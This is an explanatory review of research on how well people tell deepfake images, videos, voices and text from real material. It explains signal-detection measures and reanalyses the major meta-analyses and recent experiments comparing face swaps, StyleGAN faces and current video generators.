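# How accurately people detect deepfakes: the meta-analyses and the trend across generations of generators

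## How studies measure whether people can spot deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video, voice recording or text made or altered with AI to pass for real. The word dates from 2017, when a Reddit user called u/deepfakes began sharing such videos, according to *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a systematic review of 40 studies. Psychologists and computer scientists have since run many experiments on whether people can tell deepfakes from genuine material. The most prominent review to pool the results, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), covered 56 papers and put accuracy near chance. "Near chance" can mean two different things, depending on which kind of accuracy a researcher means.

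Reviewers also define "deepfake" differently. Somoray and colleagues excluded wholly invented faces because they wanted to focus on the fakes with the most potential for harm, which imitate an existing person. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) included only faces.

### The kinds of fake

The first deepfakes were face swaps, in which software replaces one person's face in a picture or video with another's and leaves the body and background unchanged. Many experiments take their clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, a collection of more than 100,000 real and manipulated videos of volunteers.

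StyleGAN, a family of face generators first released in 2018, produces portraits of people who do not exist. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates face images and a second classifies images as generated or real. The first is trained until the second misclassifies its images as real. Experimenters have mostly used StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3.

Diffusion models, which became widely available in 2022, start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. A written description usually guides the process, so the image can show almost any scene.

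The newest fakes are whole video clips, generated from a written prompt (text-to-video) or a starting picture (image-to-video). Recent experiments have used models such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Voice cloning, which imitates a particular speaker, has developed over the same period.

### The basic experiment

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran what is now the usual test in *Sure Enough to Share?*. Each of their 973 American participants watched 18 short silent videos of everyday scenes, nine AI-generated and nine filmed. The researchers made the fakes with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney and paired each with real footage of the same topic, but no participant saw both versions. Participants labelled each clip "AI-generated" or "human-made" and were right 62.5% of the time.

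Experiments with still images follow the same plan. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed 280 people 20 faces each, drawn at random from 50 StyleGAN2 images and 50 photographs, without telling them what proportion were fake. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, had 2,203 students rate 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real), and 1,901 students rate 70 videos. Some researchers show a real and a fake item side by side and ask which is fake. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used both single faces and pairs.

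Studies include real items as well as fakes because, if every item were fake, a participant who answered "fake" each time out of suspicion would get a perfect score, and researchers could not tell that person from an expert.

### Four kinds of accuracy, and bias

Accuracy on fakes is the share of fake items that people call fake, and accuracy on real items is the share of real items that people call real. The false-alarm rate is the share of real items that people call fake, which equals one minus accuracy on real items. Overall accuracy is the share of all items that people classify correctly. When a study uses equal numbers of real and fake items, overall accuracy is the average of the other two accuracies.

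Papers use these labels inconsistently. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues treat "real" as the positive answer, so their 69% "false positive rate" for faces is the share of fake faces that people judged real. By the definition above, their false-alarm rate is 33%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* likewise counts a "hit" when listeners judge a human voice to be human.

Response bias, the tendency to answer "real" or "fake" regardless of what is shown, can be strong. Bray and colleagues describe an earlier video experiment in which participants answered "authentic" 67.43% of the time, even though they knew each clip had a 50% chance of being authentic. Their overall accuracy was 57.6%. If half the clips were fake, these figures mean that participants recognised about 75% of the real clips and only about 40% of the fakes.

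Bias also shifts easily. In the experiment by Bray and colleagues, unaided participants scored 52% on fakes and 68% on real faces. Another group received a list of telltale flaws, such as mismatched earrings or warped backgrounds, with a reminder under each image. That group scored 69% on fakes but 60% on real faces. It labeled about 11 of 20 images as deepfakes, compared with 8 in the unaided group. Its overall accuracy was 64%, compared with 60%, and the differences among the study's four groups were too small to rule out sampling error.

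### Sensitivity

Researchers use signal detection theory, a 1950s framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, to separate ability from bias. The theory assumes that each item gives the viewer an impression of fakeness, which is stronger on average for fakes. The impressions from real and fake items overlap because some real photographs look odd and some fakes look fine. The viewer calls everything above a certain threshold fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false alarms. A viewer can catch more fakes with fewer false alarms only if the gap between the two sets of impressions is wider.

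Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the size of that gap in standard deviations. With fakes as the thing to detect, the formula in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, becomes

d′ = z(accuracy on fakes) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. A d′ of zero means that people do not separate fake from real at all, and *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes a value of 3 as close to perfect. A negative d′ means that people call real items fake more often than they call fakes fake.

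The measure of bias, c, is the average of the same two z-scores with the sign reversed, so positive values indicate a lean towards answering "real". Xue and colleagues found a mean d′ of 0.66 and a c of 0.024, so their participants had modest ability and hardly any bias. Some authors use the opposite sign for c, and the sign also flips if "real" is the thing to detect. Neither choice changes d′.

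### Two meanings of "chance"

In a hypothetical study, one group labels 30% of fakes and 10% of real items as fake. Its accuracy on fakes is 30%, far below 50%, but its accuracy on real items is 90%, so its overall accuracy is 60% and its d′ is −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76. A second group labels 26% of fakes and 26% of real items as fake. Its overall accuracy is the average of 26% and 74%, or 50%, and its d′ is zero. The groups' accuracy on fakes differs by only four points, but only the first group can tell fakes from real items.

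In a balanced test, the chance level for overall accuracy is 50%. Favoring one answer doesn't change this for people who can't tell real from fake, because whatever they gain on one kind of item they lose on the other. Accuracy on fakes alone has no fixed chance level. People who can't tell the difference call fakes fake as often as they call real items fake, so the chance level is the false-alarm rate, which varies from study to study. A headline such as "people spot only 43% of AI videos, worse than a coin toss" is therefore mistaken to compare the 43% with 50% instead of with the study's false-alarm rate.

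The 43% comes from *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), which tested 87 people on text-to-video and other clips. The same participants called 36% of the real footage fake, so they did slightly better than guessing. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists who labelled 22 clips. The table lists these results beside those of the invented groups. The d′ values for the real studies are calculated from the published group rates; averaging d′ over individual participants would give slightly different figures.

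| Test | Accuracy on fakes | False-alarm rate | Average of accuracy on fakes and on real items | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented group with some ability | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.76 |
| Invented group with none | 26% | 26% | 50% | 0 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, StyleGAN2 faces | 31% | 33% | 49% | −0.06 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 50% | 25% | 63% | 0.67 |
| *Reality Perception Gap*, videos | 44.5% | 33.1% | 56% | 0.30 |
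| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video | 43% | 36% | 54% | 0.18 |

In a study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, students labeled exactly half of the fake videos as fake, but only a quarter of the real ones. The difference between the two rates suggests they were not just guessing, even though the rate for fake videos alone would look like chance.

People who score low on fakes may also be doing worse than guessing. In the single-face test by Gray and colleagues, two groups of untrained ordinary participants called 31% and 30% of StyleGAN3 faces fake, almost the same as the invented group with some ability. Their d′ was about −0.5. Their average d′ and c imply that they called roughly 45% of the real photographs fake. The generated faces looked more real to them than the real ones did, an effect researchers call AI hyperrealism.

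Overall accuracy is also an imperfect measure because bias lowers it when people have some ability to tell real from fake, although it stays at 50% regardless of bias when they have none. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes two people in a memory test who have the same d′ but score 84% and 74% correct, because the lower scorer says "yes" too readily. The invented group with a d′ of 0.76 would reach about 65% overall, instead of 60%, if it were no longer reluctant to answer "fake".

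The 50% baseline also applies only to tests with equal numbers of real and fake items. The human test in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covered 16,038 generated videos and 1,812 real ones, so answering "generated" every time would have scored 90%. The reviewers got 60.3% of judgments right on generated videos and 71.9% on real ones, or about 61% overall. They still had some ability to tell the two apart, since they called real videos generated in less than 28.1% of judgments. The other errors on real videos were "Uncertain" answers, which never counted as correct.

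Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that yes-or-no answers cannot show whether they do. Ratings help with this problem, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used theirs to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which corresponds to the probability that a person would pick out the fake from a random pair of one fake and one real item. The AUC was 0.53 for faces and 0.67 for videos, where 0.5 means no discrimination. These results roughly agree with the d′ values in the table.

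A smaller problem is that z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so it can't be used when a participant raises no false alarms or catches every fake. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding half a response to the count of "fake" answers and one to the number of items, so nine fakes caught out of nine become 9.5 out of 10.

### What a meta-analysis does

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. The main result here is pooled accuracy, an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. Researchers report it with a confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the average given the data.

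Small samples make estimates of detection accuracy imprecise. In the experiment by Bray and colleagues, 280 people had a mean score of 62.2% with a standard deviation of 14.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60.5% to 63.9%. With 20 people and the same spread, the interval would extend more than six points on either side of the mean, too wide to distinguish mediocre performance from fairly good. Bray and colleagues criticize several earlier video studies for using samples of 14, 20 and 30 people.

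If tests used equal numbers of real and fake items, and the confidence interval around pooled overall accuracy includes 50%, the data are compatible with people having no ability, on average, to tell real from fake. The same interval around pooled accuracy on fakes alone would not support that conclusion, because participants might have labeled an average of only 30% of real items as fake, which would suggest some ability to tell them apart.

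Studies can also differ by more than sampling error would produce, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Suppose half of a set of large studies find 45% accuracy and the other half 65%, each to within two points. The pooled figure is 55%, which matches none of their results. Adding more studies of both kinds would narrow the interval around 55%, but it wouldn't make 55% a better prediction of the next study's result. Meta-analysts often use a random-effects model, which assumes each study has its own true accuracy and estimates how much those values vary. Somoray and colleagues thought the studies they reviewed differed too much in design and measurement to pool, so they summarised them in words.

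When results are heterogeneous, analysts look for moderators, which are features of the studies, such as publication year or type of fake, that might explain the variation. They may compare the pooled accuracy of face-swap studies with that of StyleGAN studies, or check whether accuracy is lower in more recent studies. But these features are not randomly assigned. A recent study may use a newer generator and also recruit different people, show shorter clips and discard the clumsier fakes, so analysts cannot easily tell which of these lowered accuracy.

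A within-study comparison, which tests several generators in one experiment under the same conditions, removes much of that doubt. Sarfraz and colleagues had every participant judge every clip, and participants correctly identified 79% of image-to-video fakes but 43% of text-to-video fakes. Differences in recruitment or instructions cannot explain that gap. Participants also called 36% of real clips fake, so 36% is the rate at which they would flag either type of fake if they could not tell it from real video.

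## What the systematic reviews and meta-analyses found

Diel and colleagues searched PubMed, ScienceGov, JSTOR, Google Scholar and reference lists in June and October 2024 for experiments on how well people detect high-quality deepfakes. They found 56 papers with 86,155 participants and took 137 results from them. Pooled accuracy was 55.54% (95% confidence interval 48.87% to 62.10%). The table gives their figures for each medium and for people who had training or aids. Its last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the confidence intervals, of how much the individual results vary.

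| Kind of deepfake | Results pooled | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Implied standard deviation among results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without help | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% | 28 points |
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% | 32 points |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% | 24 points |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% | 28 points |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% | 24 points |
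| All, with training or aids | 15 | 65.14% | 55.21–74.46% | 19 points |

Every interval for unaided people includes 50%. The review's preprint was titled *As good as chance*, and its abstract described performance as "consistently at chance level". The published abstract reports the same numbers but claims only that detection was "not significantly above chance", which is all the numbers support.

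### Why the interval does not prove chance performance

An interval from 48.87% to 62.10% includes both 50% and 60%, and its midpoint is above 55%, so the data are compatible with either no ability to detect deepfakes or a modest one. The uncertainty is clearest for audio, which has the highest pooled accuracy of the four media but an interval from 38% to 83%. That interval supports chance performance no better than it supports accuracy of about 75%. A narrow interval around 50%, such as 48% to 52%, would be evidence that people perform at chance.

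The overall interval is wide mainly because the results disagree. Its half-width of 6.6 points corresponds to a standard error of about 3.4 points (6.6 divided by 1.96). If the 67 results were independent and equally weighted, their standard deviation would be the standard error times the square root of 67, or about 28 points (3.4 × 8.2). This is a rough estimate because meta-analysts rarely weight results equally, they often transform percentages before averaging them, and several results can come from one paper. The audio estimate is especially uncertain because it comes from only eight results.

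Sampling error explains very little of a spread that large. Bray and colleagues tested 280 participants, and the mean accuracy had a standard error of about 0.9 points. If 67 studies of that precision had all measured the same true accuracy, the pooled interval would extend only 0.2 points either side of the average. Even with 20 people in each study, it would extend only 0.8 points.

If the results followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of 28 points would put about a third of them below 28% or above 83%. To score below 28% overall on a balanced test, people would have to misjudge more than 72% of the items, which is hard to do by guessing. But accuracy on fakes alone can easily fall that low if people mostly answer "real". Bray and colleagues found eight earlier video studies in which accuracy ranged from 23% to 87% on fakes and from 75% to 88% on real videos. Many of the 67 results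 may therefore be accuracies on fakes, which makes it unclear what the 55.54% measures.

The published abstract doesn't make clear whether the pooled figure is mostly accuracy on fakes. It refers to "deepfake detection rates (sensitivity)", and in medical testing "sensitivity" means the share of true cases that a test catches, which here would be accuracy on fakes. But the abstract also uses the word for d′. If the pooled figure is mostly accuracy on fakes, the right benchmark is how often people call real items fake, not 50%. In the video studies that Bray and colleagues listed, people called 12% to 25% of real videos fake, and a 57% detection rate would be far above that.

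### The odds ratio and the "39%"

Diel and colleagues also pooled 62 odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 75% accuracy means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. The pooled value was 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79, which they convert in the abstract to "39% detection accuracy, below chance". The corresponding figures are 45% for audio, 35% for images, 40% for text, and 40% for video.

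The 39% comes from dividing 0.64 by 1.64. That conversion holds only if the comparison odds are even, meaning that the accuracy on the other side of the ratio is 50%. The abstract does not state the comparison. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, take the meta-analysis to show that manipulated videos are harder to identify than authentic ones, which suggests that the comparison is with accuracy on real items. In that case

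odds of being right on fakes = 0.64 × odds of being right on real items

If people were right about 70% of real items (odds of 2.33), an odds ratio of 0.64 would put their accuracy on fakes at about 60% (odds of 1.49). If they were right about 80% of real items, the same odds ratio would put their accuracy on fakes at 72%.

On this reading the odds ratio also agrees with the pooled accuracy. People who were right about 61% of real items and 50% of fakes would have an odds ratio of 0.64 and an overall accuracy of 55.5% on a balanced test. Their d′ would be about 0.28, a weak ability with a lean towards answering "real". The literal 39% fits much less well. To reach 55.54% overall while catching only 39% of fakes, people would have to be right about 72% of real items, and the odds ratio would then be about 0.25. (Both calculations treat the 55.54% as overall accuracy and assume that similar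 studies lie behind the two pooled figures.)

The ratio could also compare how often people call fakes fake with how often they call real items fake. A value of 0.64 would then mean that people suspect real items more than fakes, and their accuracy on a balanced test would be below 50%. That is hard to reconcile with a pooled accuracy above 50%. The 0.64 most likely means that people recognise real items more often than fakes, and the 39% should not be quoted as the share of deepfakes people catch.

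Pooled d′ values would be the best evidence on ability, and Diel and colleagues found that these did not differ significantly from zero either. But if the 137 results are the total across all three measures, subtracting the 67 accuracies and 62 odds ratios leaves only eight d′ values.

### Nearly the same average, the opposite verdict

Stockner and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to still images of faces. They included 36 studies containing 51 experiments and 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, about half a percentage point higher than in the broader review, and the researchers concluded that people perform above chance.

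A small difference in precision can determine whether an average is distinguishable from chance, which is 50%. With a margin of error of 6.6 points, the interval around an average of 55.54% includes 50%, whereas the interval around 56.1% excludes it if the margin is below 6.1 points. With 51 equally weighted experiments, that requires a standard deviation among results of less than about 22 points, slightly below the 24 points implied for images in the table above. Results would plausibly vary less among experiments that all use still faces than among a mix of experiments on voices, essays and videos.

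The two reviews therefore disagree mainly about whether the average is distinguishable from 50%, and much less about how well people perform. For faces, Stockner and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since the image figure in the earlier review rests on 18 results. They also warn against reading much practical value into their average. On a balanced test, 56.1% means about six more correct answers per hundred than guessing would give. That could fairly be called "near chance", a description other researchers use. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how people detect fake face images, identified nine earlier face studies and cites five of them as evidence of near-chance performance.

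Stockner and colleagues also found that accuracy was significantly higher for real faces than for fake ones, which is the same direction as the likelier reading of the 0.64. Soprano and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own test of videos with sound, where participants rarely called authentic videos manipulated but missed many of the manipulated ones.

Results varied considerably in the face review too. Stockner and colleagues tested four possible moderators: publication year, study quality, type of deepfake, and how participants gave their answers. The abstract reports that these affected both overall accuracy and the gap in accuracy between real and fake faces. It doesn't give the direction or size of the effects, so it doesn't show whether accuracy was lower in newer studies or which type of fake was hardest to detect.

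### Two reviews that did not pool

Somoray and colleagues searched five databases in December 2022 and again in December 2023, and included unpublished work and dissertations. Their review covered 40 studies from 30 records, with samples of 19 to 11,088 people. The studies' measures varied too much to pool.

In 19 studies, participants saw items one at a time and said whether each was fake. Thirteen used rating scales, some of which asked how credible a video was or whether a politician had really said something. One experiment scored people by their confidence, so a correct answer given with 82% confidence earned 0.82. Other researchers did not mention fakes and waited to see whether anyone brought them up. In those studies detection ranged from 0% to 83.5%, and a low figure may only mean that participants weren't looking for fakes.

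In studies that directly asked people to identify fakes, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%. The highest figure came from a test in which people saw a real and a manipulated face together and picked the fake. When the same study showed faces one after another, accuracy was 69.92%. Even the lowest figure is higher than the pooled averages in both meta-analyses, but the fakes were different. Nearly all the visual fakes in these studies were face swaps or lip-syncs, in which software alters a speaker's mouth to match new audio.

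A newer review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), covers 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Ramos found 22,541 records in one database, screened the 1,200 most relevant, and also chose not to pool the results. Accuracy ranged from 28% (20 language instructors judging translations) to 100% (two expert poets judging poetry). Of the 34 estimates, 24 were for text, seven for images and three for voices. Eight had confidence intervals entirely above 50%, including all three for voices, and one had an interval entirely below 50%.

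Ramos concludes that people do not reliably beat chance, but the method makes that conclusion too easy to reach. It calculates intervals as if each participant gave a single right-or-wrong answer, even though participants usually judged many items. For the 280 people in the experiment by Bray and colleagues, this gives a margin of error of nearly six percentage points instead of 1.7. With 20 raters, the margin is more than 20 points, so the method would usually miss a modest ability to detect deepfakes. Ramos also counts a voice-clone study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid among those reporting a lack of confidence that people beat chance, although its interval lies entirely above 50%.

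### Which fakes the reviews cover

The reviews overlap less than their titles suggest. Somoray and colleagues accepted only studies that examined some influence on detection, such as a training method or a trait of the viewer. They rejected 16 papers, after reading them in full, for using wholly synthetic faces, so their review provides little evidence about StyleGAN portraits. Stockner and colleagues left out all the video experiments that make up most of the Somoray review. Diel and colleagues accepted every medium but required high-quality fakes, which probably lowers the average accuracy by removing easy items.

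| Review | Material | Latest search | Size | Accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somoray and colleagues | Mostly face-swap and lip-sync videos; some audio and altered photographs | December 2023 | 40 studies | 57.6–75.43% (range of averages, direct questions) |
| Diel and colleagues | High-quality audio, images, text and video | October 2024 | 56 papers | 55.54% (pooled) |
| Stockner and colleagues | Still faces | Not given in the abstract | 36 studies | 56.1% (average) |
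| Ramos | Mostly text; some images and voices | 2026 | 30 studies | 28–100% (range, no pooling) |

None of the four reviews gives an average accuracy for current text-to-video models. Somoray and colleagues included studies published between 2018 and 2023, but their review came out in 2025, and by then the face swaps in those studies were several generations behind. Diel and colleagues last searched for studies before Veo 3 and Sora 2 were released in 2025, so their 57.31% accuracy for video applies to earlier methods. The Ramos review is recent enough to include newer generators but is mostly about text.

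### Training and aids

Both meta-analyses found that people were more accurate when they had help. In the Diel review, aided accuracy was 65.14%, almost ten points above the unaided average, and its confidence interval excluded 50%. In the face review, it was 62.2%, about six points above the unaided average. Both reviews compared different sets of experiments, so easier fakes or more attentive participants could explain part of the difference. In the Diel review, the confidence intervals for aided and unaided accuracy overlap between 55.21% and 62.10%.

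The 65.14% figure combines several kinds of help. Diel and colleagues list training with feedback, support from an AI detector, and "deepfake caricaturization", in which software exaggerates a fake's flaws to make them visible. Only the training is meant to improve the viewer's own ability. A person who copied a detector that was right 80% of the time would score 80% without seeing any difference between real and fake items.

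Somoray and colleagues examined each method of improving detection separately, which makes their results more useful. Neither paying people for correct answers nor telling them about the dangers of deepfakes made a difference. Written tips about common flaws failed in two experiments but worked in a third, where participants also learned after each item whether they had been right. Two training programs that used example videos beat control groups, and showing people an AI detector's prediction also helped. Warning labels made viewers doubt authentic videos as well as fake ones, which is a change in response bias. None of the experiments in the review tested participants again later, so it can't show whether the gains last.

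Researchers still disagree about what trainers should teach. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, say that teaching people to spot specific visual flaws is largely ineffective, and they trained people to use their overall impression of a face instead. A second team, at the University of Victoria in Canada, repeated the experiment with new participants and saw them improve just as much, according to the Australian National University's announcement, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*.

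## How accuracy changed from early face swaps to current video models

Accuracy has not fallen steadily as generators have improved. Some newer fakes are much harder to spot than older ones, while others are easier. Fakes from the same year often differ as much in difficulty as fakes made five years apart. The best evidence on the trend comes from comparisons within a single study.

### Face swaps

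In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) showed each of 143 people, mostly computer science students, 60 still frames from face videos. Half the frames were fake, and each stayed on screen for two, four or six seconds. Overall accuracy was 72% on uncompressed frames, 71% on lightly compressed ones and 61% on heavily compressed ones. Some of the fakes came from Face2Face, a program that copies one person's expressions onto another person's face without changing who the person is. Viewers found these fakes harder to spot than the face swaps. Rössler and colleagues attributed the difference to the subtler traces that Face2Face leaves.

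Korshunov and Marcel (2020) used whole videos in *Deepfake detection*. They picked 60 fakes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, sorted them into five groups of 12 by how visible the flaws were, and added the 60 originals. Sixty students and staff at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, each judged 40 videos. They recognised 24.5% of the most convincing fakes and 71.1% of those in the second-easiest group. They recognised 82.2% of the originals and answered "I do not know" for some of the rest, so they mistook at most 17.8% of the originals for fakes. Because this is below 24.5%, they may have done slightly better than guessing even on the most convincing fakes.

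That 47-point range comes from a single dataset. A researcher who used only the most convincing group would have concluded that people could hardly detect the face swaps of 2020, while one who used the second-easiest group would have concluded that people detected them fairly well.

An early within-study comparison, in *VideoForensicsHQ* (2020), did find a steep drop in detection. Its 61 participants, again mostly computer scientists, identified 85.7% of fakes made with an older method, Neural Textures, but only 34.2% of the new ones. They also called 15% of the real videos fake, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 for the older fakes and 0.6 for the newer ones. But the researchers set out to build a collection of high-quality fakes, so the drop may reflect careful work more than a year of technical progress.

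### StyleGAN faces

Measured accuracy varies even among experiments that use the same generator, StyleGAN2. Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 49.1% in 2021, and Nightingale and Farid measured 48.2% in 2022. The unaided group in the experiment by Bray and colleagues reached 59.7%. In 2024, Frank and colleagues found accuracies between 45.9% and 49.9%, and Diel, Bäuerle and Teufel found 44.2%. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* lists these earlier results and reports a new one of about 57%.

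The accuracy results span more than 15 points and do not decline over time. An earlier test by Hulzebosch and colleagues, in 2020, found 67.6% accuracy for a mixture of the first StyleGAN and older generators. This suggests StyleGAN2 made fake faces harder to spot, although the evidence comes from separate experiments.

Part of the variation probably comes from which pictures researchers choose. Bray and colleagues used StyleGAN2's output without removing the flawed images, and accuracy on individual pictures, real and fake, ranged from 30% to 85%. It was below 50% for one picture in five. Researchers who discard flawed fakes before a test can therefore lower average accuracy considerably.

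### Images made from written prompts

Two recent results for images seem to contradict each other. Das's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that American adults identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, and images from models released since 2025 54% of the time.

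The 54% seems to be accuracy on fakes, given the phrase "identify AI-generated images", so whether it is close to chance depends on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 25%, d′ would be almost 0.8. If the 54% is overall accuracy on a balanced test, d′ would be only about 0.2. On either reading, the 17-point drop suggests that the newer images are harder to identify, provided that people judged real photographs about equally well in both cases.

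Choosing difficult images can lower accuracy to a similar level without a newer model. Pavão (2025) also found an overall accuracy of 54% in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, which used Midjourney images chosen to be difficult. The 165 participants judged 20 pictures at a time from a pool of 120 and improved little with repeated attempts. Lu and colleagues had found 64% to 66% accuracy for faces from Midjourney V5, released in 2023.

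*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (October 2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 524 people to images from one of five generators and tested them before any training. Each person judged ten single images as real or fake and picked the real photograph from each of ten pairs. The table gives average accuracy for the two groups that later received different training, combined.

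| Generator | Year | Single images | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

The first three are GANs that specialise in faces. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a diffusion model, and the GPT-5 images came from OpenAI's image generator in ChatGPT. The two groups had almost the same single-image results for StyleGAN2 (56.5% and 58.0%) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (88.0% and 89.4%). Their GPT-5 results were about seven points apart (75.1% and 82.0%), even though neither group had been trained yet, so the GPT-5 average is less certain.

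These results can fit the Epoch AI trend because the starting points differ. StyleGAN2 was very good at one narrow task, generating frontal portraits. Prompt-based generators can draw almost anything, but their faces may have been easier to spot at first, so accuracy could fall from a higher level as they improved. In the table, people found GPT-5 images harder to detect than those from the older Stable Diffusion 3.5, which supports this a little, but that compares only two models from different companies.

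### Why the newer faces were easier

The choice of real photographs probably exaggerated the difference. They came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr that was also used to train StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 faces therefore tend to share the framing, lighting and camera quality of the real pictures in the test. The Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 images were generated from written prompts that didn't require them to match that style, so participants could have picked them out by style without noticing any flaws. Researchers could test this by comparing GPT-5 portraits with professional studio photographs, which would presumably be harder to tell apart.

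Annotators who examined 100 images from each generator did find a difference in style. They judged more than half of the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 images "overly perfect and idealized", but none of the GAN images. The GPT-5 images had no malformed teeth, odd pupils or mismatched earrings, the flaws that advice on spotting deepfakes often mentions, so their polished look may have given them away. The images were not retouched, and a forger who edited them or asked for a less flattering portrait might fool more people.

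StyleGAN3 faces were easier to detect than StyleGAN2 faces, and a shared photo collection and a polished style do not obviously explain why. The annotators found abnormal skin patterns in more than half of the StyleGAN3 images and in at most a fifth of the StyleGAN2 images. These patterns, which include small oval or diamond shapes, are hard to see unless the picture is enlarged, so it is unclear how much they helped untrained viewers.

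Familiarity could also affect accuracy, because people have seen many images from ChatGPT and few from StyleGAN2. Participants aged 18 to 24 were more accurate than older ones, especially on images from GPT-5, Stable Diffusion and GRAM-HD. But few people are likely to have seen images from GRAM-HD, a research model, so better eyesight or closer attention could explain the age difference just as well.

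Training on typical flaws raised accuracy in 13 of the study's 20 conditions, and the 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline.

### Current video models

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) directly compared recent video generators with older kinds of fake. Their new dataset, DF26, contains videos of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The fakes come from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, they used Celeb-DF++, which consists of altered celebrity interviews, and DeepSpeak v2, another collection of manipulated videos of people talking.

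An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. Each session had 30 silent five-second clips, with five real and five fake clips from each of three datasets. Participants did not know the proportion of fakes and could replay each clip up to ten times. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes from DF26, compared with 74.5% from Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% from DeepSpeak v2. Accuracy on real clips was similar for all three, at 76.0%, 75.5% and 72.8% respectively.

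Participants called 52.6% of the fake DF26 clips fake but only 24.0% of the real ones, so on average they could still tell the two apart, though less well than with the other datasets. Shykula and colleagues nevertheless describe 52.6% as barely above chance, and their paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore".

Detection rates also varied widely by generator. Participants recognised 76.5% of clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% from Alibaba's Wan 2.6, but only 47.5% from Google's Veo 3.1. For image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3, an open model by Lightricks, the rate was 25.2%, almost equal to the false-alarm rate. Each figure is based on roughly 100 to 130 answers and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences are unreliable.

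Release date predicts these results poorly. Wan 2.6 came out five months after Wan 2.2, yet participants recognised 75.2% of its text-to-video clips, compared with 52.1% for Wan 2.2, although the Wan 2.6 clips did not include official statements, one of the dataset's three settings. Video quality ratings are no better a predictor. Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but its clips were the easiest to spot. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, and participants missed more than half of its clips.

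### Recalculating the comparison with face swaps

Most of the fakes in Celeb-DF++ are not face swaps, so the 22-point gap between DF26 and Celeb-DF++ is not a clean measure of progress since the face-swap era. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify eight of the 22 methods in *Celeb-DF++* as face swaps. Seven others are reenactment methods, which make a person's face follow someone else's movements, and the remaining seven animate a face to match a sound recording. Some of these are recent, such as FLOAT, an audio-driven method published in 2025. Participants recognised 88.0% of its clips.

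The table regroups the answers that Shykula and colleagues published for each generator. The DF26 counts give 51.1%, below the 52.6% in the paper's main text.

| Fakes | Recognised as fake | Accuracy on fakes | False-alarm rate for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26, all | 588 of 1,151 | 51.1% | 24.0% |
| DF26, text-to-video | 466 of 803 | 58.0% | 24.0% |
| DF26, image-to-video | 122 of 348 | 35.1% | 24.0% |
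| Celeb-DF++, all | 858 of 1,152 | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| Celeb-DF++, face swaps | 231 of 394 | 58.6% | 24.5% |
| Celeb-DF++, reenactment and audio-driven | 627 of 758 | 82.7% | 24.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2, all | 803 of 1,151 | 69.8% | 27.2% |

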